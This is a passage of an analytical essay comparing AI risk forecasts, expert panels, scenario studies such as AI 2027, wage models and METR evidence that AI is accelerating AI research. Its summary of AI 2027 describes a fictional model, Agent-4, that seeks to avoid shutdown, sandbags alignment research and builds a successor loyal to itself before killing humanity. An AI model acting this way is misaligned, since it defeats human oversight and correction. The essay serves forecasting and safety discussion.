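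The institute recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics. The concerned participants were specialists in AI risk, many of them recommended by staff at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which paid for the project. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were domain experts. Both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

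The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard, and the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptical group's. By then, participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the remaining gap. This result is better evidence on Field's question than a correlation, although it comes from only 22 people, whom the institute had chosen because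 they disagreed.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events whose happening or not happening by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. Good ones were hard to find. An event can be expected to bring the two sides closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, and these groups mostly expected similar things by 2030. Suppose both sides give an event a 50% chance. If it happens, the concerned side's estimate rises from 20% to 30%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 10%, while the skeptics hardly move. The gap is equally likely to grow or shrink by about ten points, so on average it stays the same.

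One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group would have been somewhat reassured if AI progressed for years without such a finding. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

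The groups also largely agreed that very capable AI is coming. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. The skeptics expected the change to be slower, and they expected people to respond to problems as they appeared.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. This question includes milder outcomes than the one about 2100, so the skeptics' 30% is not an estimate for extinction alone. Still, they were not confident that AI would turn out well. Their long-run forecast is compatible with the slow losses that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe, and someone who shares it could reasonably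 fund strong institutions before research on a takeover this century.

### What divides people in public arguments

People may argue differently in public than in a long private discussion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, examines public arguments. The revised version analyzes 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, on which many AI researchers and executives have been guests.

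They used several language models to break what each guest said about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for where the two were incompatible. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling another disagreement would not also settle it.

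| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks a variety of good AI systems can contain the bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs, but disagree about whether the job losses will correct themselves and what society owes the people harmed.

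This agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that differing causal models and forecasts contribute more to disagreement than moral conflict does. If so, better evidence could in principle resolve much of it. However, both studies may understate the role of values because they compare optimists with pessimists about the same risk. Neither had participants weigh lost jobs against a small chance of extinction. Values could matter far more in that choice, as they do when Müller and Spielkamp refuse to trade present rights against future lives.

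Podcast guests are not a sample of experts. The models also had to infer about 43% of the value premises, which were unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction was mostly accurate, but what guests say on air may not be what persuaded them.

### The latest rounds of the expert panel

The surveys from 2023 and 2024 came before much of AI's recent progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a newer project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy roughly every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts' early forecasts generally fell far short of those of the heads of AI companies.

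In April and May 2026, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 means a change comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and the experts thought that level of importance as likely as Levels 9 and 10 combined. The scale does not measure whether people will keep control of AI.

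Over nine months, the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The panel also forecast AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that beats a professional in the top tenth at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person. This standard is easier to meet than the one for strong AGI, which has to be cheaper than people and at least as good as the best of them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

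That date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives. It is also a forecast of what the panel will agree on. Taken as one person's forecast, the numbers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. Lifland and Halstead's November forecast differs from this one by decades.

For an earlier question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected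 the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round, in which participants forecast whether AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people. They also forecast losses from cybercrime and democratic backsliding in large economies. Having the same people forecast both catastrophes and transition problems makes the two easier to compare, but a count of deaths would still miss a peaceful and permanent loss of control.

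### How much to trust the forecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so, and their record on AI is worse. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

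An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so a single miss proves little. But the superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on other tests. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, which covered many topics besides AI.

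The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey made similar errors. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI's help in November 2026.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Even Todd, who was among the more bullish forecasters, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

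These results are a good reason to discount the panel's later dates for AGI. They are weaker evidence about how quickly AI will change working life, because progress on a mathematics benchmark doesn't depend on hospitals, courts or clinical trials. Kokotajlo's mixed record from 2021 also suggests that people who forecast the technology well may not forecast its social effects as well.

They are even weaker evidence about extinction, for which no forecaster has a track record. The skeptics in "Roots of Disagreement" already expected very capable AI by 2100, so its early arrival would not by itself refute them. But they were counting on society to notice problems and respond to them. A skeptic who now expects the same systems decades sooner has to work out how much that 0.12% estimate depended on having the extra time.

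## What scenario studies show

Scenario writers have to explain how a catastrophe would happen, by stating some assumptions about AI and tracing what would follow from them. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe without giving such an explanation. A scenario is a forecast only if its writer also gives a probability. For example, the claim "If AI companies automate their research in 2027, governments will have a few months to respond" could be correct even if automation in 2027 is very unlikely.

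A *storyline* follows one sequence of events in detail. A *set of contrasting futures*, such as *Advanced AI possible futures* from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes several different worlds so that planners can test a policy in each. An *economic model* uses equations, so anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the result.

Writers also use scenarios to recommend a course of action. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the later scenario as a proposal for about a decade of slower, more transparent AI development. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed instead for predictive accuracy, and they wrote each period as their best guess about what would follow the one before. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.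 Their median dates were later than those in the story.

### The storyline of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American developer is ahead. Events mostly continue existing trends until the end of 2026. OpenBrain uses its models to help its researchers, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. Late that year, a cheap new model severely disrupts the job market for junior programmers. People who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

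In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power and Agent-3 is not yet good at choosing which ones to run. OpenBrain then trains it to choose better. By August, AI outperforms the best human researchers at every part of AI research, and by December it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

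OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, has goals that nobody intended, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and honesty could be checked only in a few areas. Its goals include continuing to do research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down, and it quietly does poor work on any alignment research that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks. In October, someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press. The company's Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

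The story has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and senior officials come to depend on the successor's advice. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control, and the AI later kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote to show a more hopeful outcome, outside researchers help OpenBrain build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials. The group uses its power in ways largely good for the world, though nobody could have forced it to.

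In AI 2027, loss of control is the urgent problem by autumn 2027, and mass unemployment comes later. In the race ending, most people lose their jobs in 2028, after humans have lost control of AI, and the AI manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. A retraining program would make little lasting difference in that world. In the slowdown ending, the most serious remaining danger is the concentration of power.

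A reader commenting on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI's effects, objected to this order of events. The reader thought the scenario greatly underestimated public anger over job losses, and predicted that voters in both parties would demand the closure of AI laboratories. *AI 2027* does include a public backlash, with 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem, but its fictional government placates the public and continues the race. If the reader is right, job losses could help determine whether anyone builds superintelligence, but only if they come early enough, and in *AI 2027* most of them come too late.

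### A world in which people supervise AI

The second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's. The scenario has no characters or dates. People and organizations remain in control, and supervising AI makes up a growing share of their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this change to the one in factories, where machines took over much of the manual labor and workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs and handle paperwork at the terminal. Software may take over highway driving long before it can do the rest of the job.

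Much of the remaining human work would take place between AI systems, where people specify what each system should do and check the result. Firms would be tempted to remove these people and let AI run the whole process, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting errors to discourage firms from doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect most jobs to disappear all at once. When machines make something cheap, its value falls relative to human labor, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Inequality, job losses in particular occupations and other systemic harms would therefore arrive at different times in different industries, over decades. In Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario, these harms are the main problems throughout the period.

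Suppose a foundation pays for a course that teaches unemployed programmers to manage teams of AI agents. In Narayanan and Kapoor's world, the course could prepare people for a whole career. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful by June 2027, and workers elsewhere are displaced about a year later. The course would be popular at first in either world, so the foundation could not tell from high demand in the first year which world it was in.

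### What happens to wages on the way to AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation would affect wages before AI can do everything. It divides work into small tasks ordered by complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises as technology improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor replacement for another, just as a restaurant cannot make up for a lack of waiters by cooking more food.

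A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. Suppose a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task that both can do. With a moderate assumption about how poorly one task replaces another, output *Y* and the wage *w* are

*Y* = 1 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

*w* = ((1 − Φ) × *Y*/*L*)²

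These formulas apply as long as people earn more from the tasks that only they can do than they would from competing with machines. Automation has two opposite effects on the wage. It increases output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also reduces 1 − Φ, which crowds the same workers into fewer tasks. Building more machines increases output without this crowding. Some invented numbers, for an economy with one worker, show both effects:

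| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 12 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| 92% | 12 | 13.0 | 1.0 |

When automation rises from 50% to 75% and nobody builds more machines, output grows by half and the wage falls by about 40%. If investment triples the number of machines, the wage doubles instead. But the wage still collapses before automation is complete. Once machines can do 92% of tasks, it has fallen to 1, the output of a single machine, although total output is four times what it was at the start. So many workers are available for the last 8% of tasks that they can earn no more there than they would by competing with machines.

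Korinek and Suh vary how quickly automation advances and whether it ever reaches the most complex tasks. In their business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, so enough difficult tasks always remain for people and wages keep rising. Machines can do every task within 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario and within five in the aggressive one. Wages collapse in both, much sooner in the five-year case, even though output grows faster than under business as usual. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could do better if AI speeds up innovation throughout the economy, and worse if a fixed supply of land or other resources limits growth.

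The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe resembles the business-as-usual scenario, because people keep finding work that machines can't do. AI advances faster in *AI 2027* than in even the aggressive scenario. In the model's terms, the two sides disagree about whether the complexity of human work has a limit and how soon AI will reach it.

Wages could collapse without making people poor. In the last row of the table, the economy produces 13 units per worker, of which one goes to wages, so most people's income would depend on who owns the machines and what the government taxes. A system for sharing the other 12 units would have to be ready before automation was complete. The model could make the transition look easier than it would be, because its workers move freely between tasks. A programmer cannot quickly retrain as a nurse, and could lose a great deal while average wages were still rising.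 The model leaves out misaligned AI, so it provides no evidence about loss of control.

### The UK government's five futures

Ahead of the international AI safety summit it hosted in 2023, the UK government published scenarios for 2030. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), its Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how well countries cooperate. The resulting scenarios are:

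- **Unpredictable advanced AI**: developers release highly capable open-source agents, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm.
- **AI disrupts the workforce**: technology companies keep control of capable but narrow systems, businesses automate many jobs, and the public turns against AI.
- **AI "wild west"**: many groups run moderately capable systems, including tools made for crime, and the authorities cannot keep up.
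- **Advanced AI on a knife edge**: a very capable general system quickly becomes part of daily life, and nobody can test it thoroughly enough to know whether it is safe.
- **AI disappoints**: progress is slow, businesses struggle to use AI, and investors lose interest.

In this set of scenarios, workers suffer most where AI is narrow and does what its owners want, and crime is worst where AI is only moderately capable, so problems don't simply get worse as AI becomes more capable. A planner who divided the future into "fast progress" and "slow progress" would miss both combinations.

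The office didn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so they can show whether a policy would work in several futures but not which future deserves the most money. Some of the scenarios have also become less plausible. The models of 2026 are already far more capable than those in "AI disappoints", although businesses could still struggle to use them, as they do in that scenario.

### How the 2021 scenario turned out

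In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story written in much the same way as *AI 2027*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024. By the yearly figures, 19 were completely right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Five of the seven wrong claims were about 2024, the most distant year. One person did the scoring in about an hour, and thought the technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society.

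Kokotajlo correctly expected developers to stop simply making models bigger and to let them work for longer before answering. He also expected AI assistants to become important in 2026. Some of his dates were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, whereas his story put this in 2024.

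His largest social error was about propaganda. He had described political campaigns using AI to persuade voters on a huge scale, and liberals and conservatives retreating into separate online worlds by 2026. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he agreed that he had basically missed this. He was not sure how large the effect of AI propaganda had been, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

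But he denied that he tends to overestimate how quickly AI spreads. In 2021 he had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. He had therefore predicted too much propaganda and too little everyday use, so a planner could not have corrected his social predictions by assuming that all social change would be slower.

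This is the record of one unusually successful scenario, which people still discuss partly because it did well. They have forgotten many others. The record shows that someone can predict five years of AI progress fairly well, but not that the typical scenario writer will.

### How closely 2026 has followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions that its writers can check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

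The group got 65% by first averaging its results within categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

During 2026, events caught up with the *AI 2027* scenario. In the Second Thoughts comments, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland wrote that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that their market value was now roughly on track. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. In the latest assessment, from November 10, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. They compared only this quantity, using METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, and did not grade the whole scenario again.

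In 2026, customers spent about as much on AI as Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined, or more, but stocks rose much less. In the story, the leading company's revenue reaches an annual rate of $55 billion by the end of the year. By Benjamin Todd's count in October, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached a rate of $100 billion by July, so at least one of them was already at $50 billion or more. The story also has the stock market rising 30% in 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (December 2026), the Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,187 on December 4, about 4% above its level at the start of the year.

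Most of these grades come from the people who made the predictions. They have been open about their misses, but they also choose what to measure. The independent *AI 2027 tracker* has a page for each prediction with evidence for and against it, but it uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one of its reference points, so the two assessments are not fully separate.

Even if all of the scenario's predictions for 2026 came true, that would be little evidence for its ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story through 2026 mainly on existing trends, and they thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they described. The events that would put existential risk first, including the appearance of Agent-4 and the vote to keep using it, all come in 2027 or later. Narayanan and Kapoor could have accepted much of the 2026 chapter, since they also expect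 models to improve quickly. Lifland thinks useful evidence about which side is right will appear before strong AGI does, but worries that people will not change their minds because no single piece of it will be conclusive.

### Planning with an uneven record

A funder who believed "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 might have spent heavily on protecting elections from AI propaganda, which seems to have done much less harm than expected.

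Kokotajlo attributes the propaganda error mostly to politics. In 2021, he thought technology companies were openly on the left and would use AI to influence public debate, which would drive conservatives to build their own platforms. Companies then became more neutral, and some supported Donald Trump. A better forecast of AI's capabilities would not have revealed this political shift.

Forecasts of AI progress are more useful for deciding when a policy has to be ready than for deciding exactly which harm it should address. A policymaker who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 could set up payments for anyone whose earnings fall sharply, whatever their occupation. That would be safer than paying to retrain people for a job that a scenario describes as secure.

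Stories about existential risk need the same caution, because they also contain predictions about people. Whether Agent-4 takes over depends on a 6–4 vote, a president who refuses to negotiate with China and a public that cannot stop the race. Political predictions like these were the least accurate kind in the 2021 scenario. The real decisions could be better or worse than the fictional ones.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher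 estimates because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though two events can never be more likely together than one of them is alone.

The vivid detail in *AI 2027* could easily make its story seem more likely to readers than it is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it "undeniably vivid" and compared some of its passages to a thriller. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo told Collier that a complete story is far less likely to be right than a few specific claims. He still thinks it is worthwhile to write out every step, because doing so can show that an idea makes more sense than it seemed to, or that it has gaps nobody can fill.

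The 11% is the chance of that exact story, and the chance of its outcome could be much higher, because AI could escape human control without a Chinese theft, a leaked memo or a committee. Estimating the chance of the outcome requires working out which steps are necessary and what could replace the others.

Slow harms are harder to turn into a memorable story. *AI 2027* has spies and secret memos, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world of people checking the work of machines, so a board member who reads both accounts will probably remember *AI 2027* better. As a precaution, board members could write down how likely they think each outcome is before reading either account, then cite specific evidence for any change afterward.

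## Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI takes over the research that improves AI, progress expected to take decades could happen within a few years. A retraining program might be out of date before its first students graduated, and researchers would have much less time to learn how to control the next systems. Few other questions affect the ranking of priorities as much. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, though they expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to remain.

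### When progress feeds on itself

Developers improve their models by using more computing power for training and by finding better methods. An AI that helps find better methods helps build its successor, which can then help more. But the successor faces harder problems, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Progress accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

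Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double its models' capability, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If every doubling makes research twice as fast, the next takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and the one after takes less than 7. If every doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next takes 15 months and the one after almost 19. AI helps the researchers in both cases, but in the second case each doubling still takes longer than the last.

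Experiments are one possible bottleneck, since they need scarce computing power however quickly an AI can think. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments. If AI makes the other half of their work ten times faster, a project takes 55% as long as before. That is a speedup of 1.8, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 2. But an AI might also choose better experiments, or get the same information from smaller ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a formula that allows for this, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to

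√(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With this formula, ten times the labor gives about 3.2 times the rate of discovery, and there is no ceiling. Much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about which of these two pictures is more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the slow supply of real-world data. As Tadepalli's argument implies, a shortage of such data could hold AI back in other fields even if an AI company had automated its own research.

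Research judgment is another possible limit. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This works well when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to train a model this way to choose research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and people may still disagree afterward.

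### How long a task AI can finish

METR tries to put capability on a scale that people can understand, the time a human expert would need for the same task. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

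*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so METR calls *h* the agent's 50% *time horizon*. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has at least an 80% chance only on tasks that take a person 10 hours or less. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

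METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, up from a little more than threefold at the older rate. Two more years of it would extend the horizon from a week's work to about two years' work.

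The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the other times (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's longest tasks attracted its most skilled workers, and outsiders lack the data to check.

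Multiplying task length by the same amount does not always increase difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it does not explain the recent growth, because the best models had passed 30 minutes well before 2026.

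### Judgment and ordinary work

Almost all of METR's original tasks had clear instructions and an answer that a computer could check. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a job its own staff do. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

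An intelligence explosion might stall on tasks like these. An AI that can run any experiment but cannot tell which ones matter would still need a person to direct it. But a low score on judgment today is limited evidence of how AI will score next year, since week-long programming tasks also looked out of reach not long ago.

Ordinary work inside AI companies seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The projections implied that by September the best models should have an 80% chance of completing a task of almost 27 hours. Naam puts the corresponding figure for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of that gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matched the models, the projections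 were still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured horizon, and that Anthropic might be far ahead of both OpenAI and Google. The claim about Anthropic can't be tested with either company's figures.

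### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff had unusual access to Anthropic, spending eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though those companies let it use their models for free.

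METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The published calculation uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

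The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR said this last figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's older models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. On this simple reading, Anthropic without AI's help would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

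METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot properly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be among the most useful parts for predicting what happens next.

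### From faster models to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a far larger boost to researchers. Overall progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

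To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in improving methods. Under her square-root formula, that speedup takes four to nine times as much research labor. Sustaining it takes still more labor as the easiest ideas run out, so she puts the boost to research labor at very roughly tenfold. She compares it to every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

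Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold boost from AI. This figure is uncertain because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

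The amount of code is another rough check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the estimate would be too high if agents write longer code than necessary.

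AI research can speed up without creating immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The concern is that there may be less time to respond than people assumed.

### How experts read the evidence

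Cotra calls the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and says that naively extrapolating compounding progress, assuming no new bottleneck appears, leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's internal data, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Some specialists had expected a much smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

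Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

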